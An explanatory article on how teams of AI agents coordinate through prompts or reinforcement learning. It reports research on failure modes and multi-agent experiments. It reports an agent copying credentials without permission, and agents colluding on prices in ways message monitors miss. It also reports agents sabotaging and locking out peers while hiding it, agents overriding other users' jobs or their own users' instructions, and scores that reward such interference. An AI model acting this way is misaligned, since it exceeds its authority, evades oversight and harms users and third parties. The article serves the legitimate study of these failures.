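# Trained and prompted coordination in teams of AI agents

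## What it means for a team of AI agents to be trained or prompted to coordinate

A team of AI agents is two or more AI systems whose actions affect a common outcome. Companies now sell such teams for programming, research and web search. Usually one agent splits a job into parts, several others work on the parts at the same time, and the first agent combines their results. The agents can be made to work together by written instructions that tell each one what to do and whom to report to, or by training in which one or more of them learned from practice with others. Many current teams probably use both. The mix matters to anyone supervising a team, because a person can read and rewrite an instruction in a minute, whereas a habit learned in training is spread over billions of numbers in the model and can be seen mainly in how the agent behaves.

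### Agents, harnesses and reinforcement learning

Each agent is built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each next piece is, given the text so far. The model becomes an *agent* when it can use tools over many steps. It repeatedly runs a program or searches the web, reads the result and chooses its next action until the task is complete. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called *subagents*, and combines their results. Some teams have no orchestrator. For example, two agents can take turns, one writing code and the other testing it. Occasionally agents form a team that nobody set up, as OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated did in July 2026.

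Around every model sits a *harness*, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and message channels. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of training methods for agent teams, writes the relation between the two as

π_θ(· | o) = LLM_θ(· | harness(o))

Here o is the raw situation (such as a list of files or another agent's report), harness(o) is the text the harness turns it into, and θ (theta) is the weights. The left-hand side, π_θ, is the agent's *policy*, which gives the probability of each possible action in that situation. The harness also determines which actions are available. If it has no command for creating a subagent, the agent cannot create one, whatever its weights.

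Harnesses can make a large difference to performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the standard harness. With the same weights and a harness that retained its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth of the output, according to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026). The test involved a single agent, but the harness matters for teams too, and their members also depend on it to reach one another.

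Language models first learn by predicting text. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The default algorithm in most of the agent-team papers that Zhang surveyed is group relative policy optimization. It has the model make several attempts from the same prompt and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above average, so its actions become more likely, while each failed attempt is 0.25 below, so its actions become less likely. The algorithm also rescales these differences. This training requires a way to recognize a good result, but no instructions for how to do the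 task.

### From prompts to weights

Since a team's results depend on both its weights and its prompts, a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let θ now stand for the weights of all the members together. Let p stand for the prompts in a broad sense, including role descriptions, rules about when to delegate, and the settings of the harness. Someone scores each finished run, and R is that score. The team's result is then

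J(θ, p) = the average of R over many runs and many tasks

J has to be an average because models' outputs are partly random, and a small early difference can change what the team does later. J also depends on the choice of tasks and of R, so calling a team "optimized" means little without naming the measure. The notation simplifies that of *STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning for teams that gives each agent its own role prompt and allows several agents to share one set of weights.

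*Prompted coordination* comes from p, without any change to θ to improve teamwork. *Trained coordination* comes from changing the θ of one or more agents based on the results of their work with other agents. Real teams fall at various points on the range between the two.

At the prompted end, a developer takes a model that nobody trained for teamwork and writes roles for it. For example, one copy writes code, and another tests it and sends failures back. The weights θ stay fixed at values from earlier training that did well on some measure of solo work. The developer changes only the prompts p, usually by hand, by watching a few runs and rewriting the instructions that went wrong. The developer often judges J by impression instead of measuring it. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that their prompt-only teams outperformed a single agent.

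A team can also learn from experience without any change to its weights. After each run, an agent reviews the log and the score and writes down a strategy, such as agreeing on a file format before splitting the work. The harness then inserts the accumulated notes into later prompts. Because p changes in response to R, this is optimization in the ordinary sense. People can read the notes, so what the team has learned is easier to inspect than a change in weights, provided that the agents follow the notes.

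A developer can train a team to coordinate by applying reinforcement learning to the orchestrator and leaving the workers unchanged. Only the orchestrator's share of θ changes, shifting toward ways of delegating that raise the team's score. Zhang considers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose orchestrator can create up to 100 subagents, the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Training the orchestrator makes θ and p harder to separate, because the orchestrator writes the workers' instructions and part of p is therefore a product of trained weights. Someone who wants to know why a worker received a bad instruction can no longer just ask the person who wrote it.

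*Joint training* goes further and updates several members on the team's result. Zhao and colleagues did this with small Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. In their programming team, the reward for agent i on each turn is

r_i = α · r_team + r_i,local

The team reward is the share of trusted unit tests (automatic checks) that the finished program passes. The local reward scores the agent's own part: for the coder, how well its code does on tests; for the tester, how often a known-correct program passes the tester's tests. The factor α, which the researchers set to 1, weighs the team reward against the local reward. This scheme can change every agent's weights while the role prompts stay the same. The local rewards are one response to the problem of *credit assignment*, deciding how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result. They also mean that training does not maximize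 the team's result alone.

### GPT-5.6: trained to delegate, then prompted

A company can also train a model to delegate and then sell it to customers who put it in a harness with their own instructions. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026 and since followed by newer models, is a good example because OpenAI has described both the training and the prompting, though not equally well.

OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5.6 "end-to-end" with three additions meant to make agents more efficient, including "native multi-agent orchestration." A primary agent assigns tasks to subagents that work in parallel, then synthesizes their results. According to the company, the model is good at choosing how many subagents to create and when, but instructions can still steer these choices.

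OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, its documentation for developers, gives an example of prompted coordination. Turning the feature on lets agents create a subagent with an initial task, queue a message for another agent, give a subagent more work, wait for an update, interrupt another agent, and list all the agents with their current status. Subagents can create further subagents. By default, at most three subagents work at once, but there is no fixed limit on how many a run creates in total or how many layers deep they go. OpenAI's service injects instructions for using these actions, and developers can add their own message. One sample message forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them, while another encourages delegation whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. Changing a sentence in p can therefore determine whether a model with the same θ forms a team.

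OpenAI has not said what score it used to train this behavior, or whether the subagents were learning alongside the agent that directed them. According to its documentation, all the agents in a request use the same model, so in the finished product the subagents have the same trained weights as the orchestrator. OpenAI could still have trained that model by rewarding only the orchestrator's decisions while fixed copies acted as subagents, or by rewarding every copy for the shared result.

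In the notation above, OpenAI chose θ to do well under some harness p₀ and score R₀, and has published neither in full. A customer runs the team with a different p and cares about a different R. Since OpenAI also supplies the six actions and the basic instructions, the customer's team may closely resemble the one in training, but an outsider can't tell how closely.

### Optimized is not the same as evaluated

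A property of a team is *optimized* if someone adjusted θ or p to improve it, and *evaluated* if someone measured it. Developers can do either without the other. The distinction is especially useful for *team-level behavior*, which is what the team does as a whole, including things that no member does alone. The table sorts four examples by what the developers have published.

| | Evaluated on the team | No published evaluation on the team |
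|---|---|---|
| **Optimized** | Quality of the programs from a jointly trained coder and tester | GPT-5.6's choice of when to delegate, and to how many subagents |
| **Not known to be optimized** | Quality of the programs from a coder and tester with role prompts alone | Whether a team of GPT-5.6 agents, taken as a whole, stays within what the user authorized |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), compares a single agent with "ultra", a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. The team scored modestly higher on all three of these benchmarks: 91.9% against 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks; 92.2% against 90.4% on BrowseComp, a search for obscure facts; and 74.3% against 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, which asks for working demonstrations of software vulnerabilities. The four agents also used more tokens than one, so the comparison can't separate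 the effect of coordination from the effect of doing more work.

All three are task scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, covers alignment, which is roughly whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI replayed internal coding work with the new model and looked for unwanted actions. It also measured how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before acting or answering. Outside groups tested for sabotage and deception. None of the alignment tests in the card evaluated a team. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assessed the model's biological capabilities, found that it could coordinate subagents on a long scientific task. The published alignment results therefore cover only individual agents, and a team's alignment has to be inferred from them.

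More training on the team's task score would not close that gap by itself. An incident in the same system card, involving a single agent, shows why. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running, and a job on a remote machine could not read its files. The model searched hidden caches for login credentials, copied them to the remote machine without permission and restarted the job. If the score measured only whether the pipeline was running, this run would score the same as one in which the agent stopped, asked for access, got it and then restarted the job.

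For any R, reinforcement learning acts on differences in score, so if two ways of working earn the same R, nothing in the algorithm favors the more acceptable one. A team's task score can leave out whether a subagent's report was accurate when the error happened not to matter, whether a person could follow the messages, and whether a restriction in the user's request was still intact after being passed down two layers. These can also change during training. If dropping a restriction tends to raise the score, training will push the team toward dropping it, even though no one meant to teach that.

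Developers can add terms to R, as the coder and tester illustrate. A tester that wrote only trivially true tests would collect its full local reward, since the known-correct program passes them all. The team reward discourages this because such tests don't help the coder. But each added term optimizes only one more thing, and someone must first think of it and find a way to score it automatically thousands of times. Good habits from individual training may also carry over to teams without special effort, but only testing the team can confirm this.

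### Why "prompted" is often a guess

For most commercial models, there isn't enough public information to sort teams into trained and prompted ones and compare them. Zhang reviewed public material up to May 2026 and found that neither OpenAI's documents on Codex nor Anthropic's on Claude Code, two products in which programming agents work in parallel, disclosed whether coordination was a target of training. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6, which came later, is more than developers usually provide, but the training section of the model's system card makes only general remarks about data and reasoning and doesn't mention teams. When the model was in preview, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had "revealed little about how it built" it. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a successor,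 is just as general.

Many teams that researchers and developers call "prompted" may therefore rest on models that had already practised delegation during training. Someone who writes three role descriptions for GPT-5.6 and sees the agents divide the work neatly has learned something about J(θ, p), but can't attribute all of the result to the role descriptions. Public weights help only partly, because a researcher can hold θ fixed and check that nothing changed, but can't tell from the weights how they were trained. In what follows, a "prompted" team is one whose builders did not change any weights to improve teamwork, though it is often unknown whether the model's developer had done so beforehand.

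### Reliability, failure modes and predictability

*Reliability* here means how consistently a team achieves the required result over repeated runs and across a stated range of conditions. J alone doesn't measure this. Suppose two teams each succeed in 80% of runs on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task on every run. If the requirement is to succeed five times in a row, the first team meets it on 80% of the tasks, whereas the second has a 33% chance of meeting it on any task (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). The range of conditions matters as much as the number of runs. A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% in the same setting, and they don't directly measure the failure rate in other settings. OpenAI included a similar caution in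 its section on GPT-6 Astra's alignment, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A *failure mode* is a recurring way of going wrong that people can describe and, ideally, trace to a cause. "Two subagents edited the same file and one overwrote the other's changes" describes a failure mode, whereas "the program didn't work" only reports a failure. This failure mode is foreseeable, and OpenAI recommends a single agent for work in which several would compete to change the same resource. The cause of a failure mode may lie in one agent's weights, the instructions, the harness, or what the training rewarded, and the remedy depends on the cause.

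*Predictability* is how accurately someone can forecast a team's behavior in a new situation from what they knew beforehand, such as test results for the individual members, a smaller team, or the same team under other prompts. A team can be predictable without being reliable, and the reverse is also possible. If a team fails every time two agents need the same file, it is unreliable on such tasks, but its owner can predict the failures and plan around them. A team that succeeds in 99 runs out of 100 may be much harder to supervise if nobody can predict how it will fail.

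## How prompts coordinate a team, and where they fail

The Research feature in Anthropic's Claude assistant, added in 2025, is one of the better-documented agent teams that a company has built mainly with prompts. *How we built our multi-agent research system* described it that June, including several early mistakes. Anthropic has since replaced the models it used, but an orchestrator with parallel subagents is still a common design.

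### One question, from instructions to answer

In one test, the company asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answer, but an agent working alone searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find it.

The orchestrator's standing instructions told it how to plan a search and when to delegate. It thought the question through and saved its plan to a separate memory, because the harness cuts off conversations longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). It then wrote a task for each subagent. For a question like this, a sensible split gives each subagent its own batch of companies. A subagent knows only its task and its own standing instructions, so it doesn't receive anything the orchestrator leaves out of the task.

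Each subagent searched, judged what it found, searched again and sent back a summary. This second handoff left out most of what the subagent had read. The orchestrator combined the summaries and could create more subagents if it saw gaps. Finally, another agent matched the claims in the report to their sources. The subagents couldn't message one another, and the orchestrator waited for a whole batch to finish before continuing. That kept the system simple, but one slow subagent could delay the rest, and the orchestrator couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone off course.

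On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This gain is relative, so if the single agent had scored 40, the team would have scored about 76. Anthropic did not give the scores. According to the engineers, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams use about 15 times as many. In their analysis of results on the BrowseComp search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more than fits in one agent's context (the text a model can consider at once).

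Early versions of Anthropic's system wasted effort. When the orchestrator gave subagents a short instruction, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The engineers then told the orchestrator to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early orchestrators also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the engineers wrote rules that called for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Someone had to notice each problem before writing a rule for it, and Anthropic did not publish how much duplication remained.

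Other harnesses take over part of the coordination. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its programming agent, describes a team whose members share a task list and message each other directly. The lead agent posts tasks and the others claim them. The harness uses a software lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task, and it keeps a task closed until any task it depends on is complete, so the agents don't have to remember these rules.

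However, the harness reports a message as sent once the message is in the recipient's mailbox file, even if the recipient hasn't read it. When a teammate submits a plan for the lead's approval, the harness approves it immediately without the lead's review, although the teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. Anthropic advises against using these teams for sequential tasks, work with many dependencies, or edits to the same file.

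### Ten handoffs and five votes

Suppose a task passes through ten handoffs and needs every one of them to succeed. Each succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The team fails 40% of the time, even though each handoff looks reliable by itself. For the team to succeed 95% of the time, each handoff would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If a check at each step caught and repaired half of the errors, the team would succeed about 78% of the time, up from 60%.

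This calculation fits some real teams well. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a team succeeded only if all ten agents took the correct final action. With one model, each agent was right 96% of the time. Independent errors would give a team success rate of 66.5%, and the reported rate was 68.9%. With another model, each agent became less accurate as the team grew, so multiplying the agents' accuracy in small teams would have greatly overestimated the success rate of large ones.

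A developer can also put several agents on the same question and take a majority vote. Suppose that five agents are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, and with independent errors the probability is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If all five always make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the other four agents use compute without improving accuracy. Real teams fall between this case and fully independent errors. If the agents gave identical answers on a random half of the questions and erred independently on the rest, the vote would be right about 87% of the time.

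Copies of one model probably don't behave independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent behaving this way would have caused only minor trouble. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

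Similarity can also help. If the ten handoffs in the first example all succeeded or failed together, the team would succeed 95% of the time instead of 60%. Shared errors help a chain because it needs every agent to be right, but they hurt a vote, which needs only most of them to be right.

### Fourteen ways to fail

These calculations treat every error alike. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors in logs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. The researchers developed a list of 14 failure modes from human experts' close reading of 150 logs, then had a language model use the list to label a collection of 1,642 logs. The percentages below are shares of all the failures labeled.

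| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognizing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%); losing earlier conversation (2.8%); disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
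| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The two most common failure modes, repeating steps and acting against one's own reasoning, can also occur when an agent works alone. The modes that most clearly require a second agent, ignoring its input and withholding information from it, together make up less than 3% of failures. This suggests that many of the failures then attributed to teams were failures of individual agents.

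Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve one of the frameworks, ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role instructions raised the share of correct programs on one set of tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Changing the workflow so that it ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the reviewers' objections had been met raised the share to 40.6%. That is a large improvement for the same underlying model, but the team still failed more than half of the tasks.

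Later work gives reasons to treat the percentages as approximate. The human annotators who developed the list agreed well on how to apply it, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Naming the main failure in a log is harder. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which condenses the list into four categories, three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds reached a kappa of only 0.62 on that question. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different language models used to judge failures can also disagree about why a run failed, even when given the same answer and definitions.

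Successful runs may contain the same errors as failed ones. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates, in which agents discussed a question over several rounds, with 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in how often the agents kept a wrong reading of the question after one of them had offered a correction, which happened in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Many of the failures emerged in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. The agents were open models, many of them small, so these rates may not carry over to stronger models.

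Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce these failures, and Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect from giving the agents explicit roles. But letting the agents look up documents cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Teams built from copies of one model also had more trouble recovering from errors than teams of different models, perhaps because the copies shared blind spots, as in the voting example.

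Cemri and colleagues studied benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong or missing answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers incidents in an agent system in daily use where no task visibly failed and every automatic detector reported no problems. People discovered the problems hours to months later. Counting failed tasks can't measure how often this kind of failure happens, and it may matter more to the person responsible for a team than most of the 14 failure modes.

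### Shared findings and shared code

Teamwork is easier when one member's mistake doesn't spoil the others' work. In its August study, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code.

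With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Per token, the team found about three times as many. But roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods. The team members built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of search without being told to. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a forum team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 vulnerabilities.

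Agents that build something together can't ignore one another's mistakes so easily. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five Claude models and three prompts. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, the second specified teams, such as programming and playtesting, and the third made one agent chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces that did not run at human speed.

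The models did differ in how they worked together. Agents propose changes to shared code as *pull requests*, which someone must accept, or merge, before they take effect. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, then Anthropic's newest model, both merged most of their changes and worked extensively on files that other agents had written.

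Judged by merge rate alone, Opus 4.8 would have seemed like a good collaborator, but it had avoided conflicts by not collaborating. That is a sensible way to divide a project with natural boundaries, but it works poorly when the parts have to fit together. Much smaller teams have the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

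### Facts that never reach the decision

Withholding and ignoring information are rare in Cemri and colleagues' list, but they become serious when a task depends on combining facts that different agents hold. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that favored the right one were each known to only one agent. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. With any of the models, a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents could reason well enough, but in groups they either did not share what they alone knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

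Telling agents to give more weight to a lone colleague is risky when that colleague may be lying, as another of the experiments shows. One agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but no one had warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An instruction to trust a lone colleague would help in the group decision but hurt here, and an instruction to be suspicious would do the reverse. Mythos 5 did best on both tests without either instruction.

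Checking the facts directly would help in both cases, but agents seldom do it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and each held private documents. The tasks ranged from legal work to contract negotiation, and the agents ran on recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If one agent wrongly reported that it could not access a website, the others accepted this and stopped trying.

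Whether agents contacted each other at all depended on the wording of the prompt. Agents tended to write to a colleague when the task said that the colleague held a certain document. Without that hint, they often contacted nobody, even though they had a directory of the other agents, and then said in their final report that the document had not been provided. Shekkizhar and colleagues extended the catalogue of failures to 20 modes for teams of this kind, including some that Cemri and colleagues had little reason to look for, such as two parties filing mismatched records of the same deal.

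### Agents that serve different people

When agents serve different people, successful coordination among the agents can be bad for everyone else. Anthropic had between three and eight agents run competing shops, all paying the same wholesale price and each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. In theory, customers go to the cheapest seller and competition pushes prices down toward cost. With a private message channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. They coordinated well, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Since the agents had exchanged no messages in the second case, someone who monitored only messages would have missed the collusion.

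The opposite problem appears when the agents' instructions conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the program on it in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. They had four hours, and the researchers ran the test 120 times per model. With every model, the agents quickly took the interference for deliberate obstruction. Without being asked to, they began to sabotage one another's work, lock one another out and hide what they were doing.

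How the fights ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others by force, or did not end within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Often the agents apologized in writing, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But the more capable Mythos models frequently locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict without their users' agreement by holding a performance contest among the three languages, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions.

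Most conflicts between users are milder than this and allow a reasonable compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios of that sort in four environments and said they would release 74 of them as the benchmark MAMUBench. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

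In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the value of the best possible plan. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, the team with messages 30% and the silent team 7%. With Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

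Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to a Claude model that judged the logs. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so comparing models only by score would reward it.

In the clinic environment, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. When a patient's details came in over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's team served 56.9% of patients successfully and its coordinator served 92.6%. When all the details came in one call, the gap was four percentage points. When Opus 5's team failed a patient whose details were spread over several calls, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run in 80% of cases,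 so missing information was often not the cause. The team booked many of these patients for a later day, which avoided moving a routine appointment but missed the deadline. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages did better than teams that could, at 81.0% against 69.5%. Agents without messaging could still read the shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

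The personal assistants had to agree on a group food order or booking in which one user had made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams with messages. Among the runs that ended with an order or booking, in 94% to 99% someone had sent the request to the agent responsible, but in only 47% to 67% was the message in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking. As with Claude Code's mailboxes, a sent message was not always read in time.

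### Which fixes worked where

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to fix the Claude teams, and different environments needed different fixes. In the fourth environment, the merge queue, four users each wanted a program change merged before a deadline, but there wasn't time to merge all four.

| Environment | Main problem | What helped | Result for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Nobody ranked the jobs | An extra agent as lead, told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
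| Merge queue | Agents merged changes in a poor order | Telling the lead and all the agents the priority order, and dropping the last change | 97% of the best possible value for both, up from 81% and 78% |
| Clinic | Agents did not book urgent patients for the same day | Rules to book the same day, use facts from other callers and finish the booking during the call | 95.3% and 91.8% success, up from 70.5% and 65.3% |
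| Personal assistants | Agents placed orders before reading their messages | Software that blocked checkout while messages were unread | 73.1% and 62.3% of failed runs succeeded when repeated |

A lead helped with the computing budget because someone had to set priorities. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priority order, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last change. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference for the personal assistants, because the lead could miss an unread message as easily as any other agent. With that rule, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 47.4% of previously failed runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

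Written rules did not fix that problem either. Paliskara and colleagues added rules against early checkout and overriding other users to a file that every agent had in its context. The teams improved but still performed well below the coordinator, and agents kept overriding other users. The software block worked better because it did not depend on an agent applying a rule at the right moment.

This also helps explain why roles did so little in the fantasy game and in Pitre and colleagues' debates. A title such as chief executive does not specify which of two conflicting changes an agent should keep. The clinic rules specified exactly what agents should do at the point where they had been going wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers told the Research orchestrator to define each subagent's task.

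The improved scores probably overstate somewhat how well the fixes work, because the researchers designed the fixes after studying how the teams failed, then tested them in the same scenarios. The best merge-queue result comes from five runs in each of three scenarios. Although the clinic team overtook its coordinator once it had the new rules, the coordinator might also have improved with them. A developer with a new kind of task would first have to find out how the team fails, which is expensive. One run of an Opus 5 team with messaging through the 74 benchmark scenarios takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

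## How a team is trained to coordinate

With reinforcement learning, developers can improve a team without first diagnosing what is wrong with it. Paliskara and colleagues needed that diagnosis before they could fix their teams. But reinforcement learning requires a great many scored attempts and leaves no written record of what the team has learned.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the harness gives each agent its prompt for a task. The agents work until they finish or reach a limit, then restart the same task from scratch, usually several times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor what the agents wrote in the higher-scoring attempts. The updated team then moves on to new tasks.

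To compare the attempts, group relative policy optimization converts each score r into an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each failure's is about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four score the same, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, so tasks that the team always or never solves are of little use in training.

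Members of a team rarely see the same things, as with the orchestrator and subagents in Anthropic's Research feature. This is called *partial observation*. In the standard mathematical model, a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, the full state of the world is hidden. Each agent receives its own observations and must choose its actions based on its own history of observations and actions. All the agents share one reward.

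During training, the software can collect every agent's output, combine the pieces and score the whole, using information that no single agent had. After training, each agent works only from what it can see. Researchers call this arrangement *centralized training for decentralized execution*. It lets agents learn habits that fit together, even if they can't check with one another while working.

### Training only the orchestrator: the Conductor

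The simplest version of the loop changes the weights of one member. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a small model to direct much larger ones. The Conductor has 7 billion weights and started from a public Qwen2.5 model. It doesn't answer questions itself. It reads a question, reasons about it and writes a plan as three lists of equal length:

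- the subtasks, in ordinary language
- the number of the worker that should do each subtask
- an access list for each subtask, which determines which earlier answers the worker will see

One programming problem was to count the stretches of a list that contain as many distinct values as the whole list. The Conductor assigned worker 2 to develop an efficient algorithm and worker 0 to implement it in Python. The first access list was empty, and the second gave worker 0 everything that came before. The harness ran the two steps in order and returned the last answer.

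The seven workers were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open-model options, including Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning. Their weights never changed, so some of them could be proprietary.

The reward was 0 if the harness could not read the three lists, 0.5 if the plan ran but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right. The model learns the format from the half point. If four plans score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training discourages only the unreadable plan. Once all the plans are readable, scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if wrong answers had scored 0.

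Training took 200 rounds of updates on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. Early on, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but seldom had one worker check another. By the end it used planners and checkers, although the reward included no term for either. It also wrote longer plans for programming problems than for factual questions.

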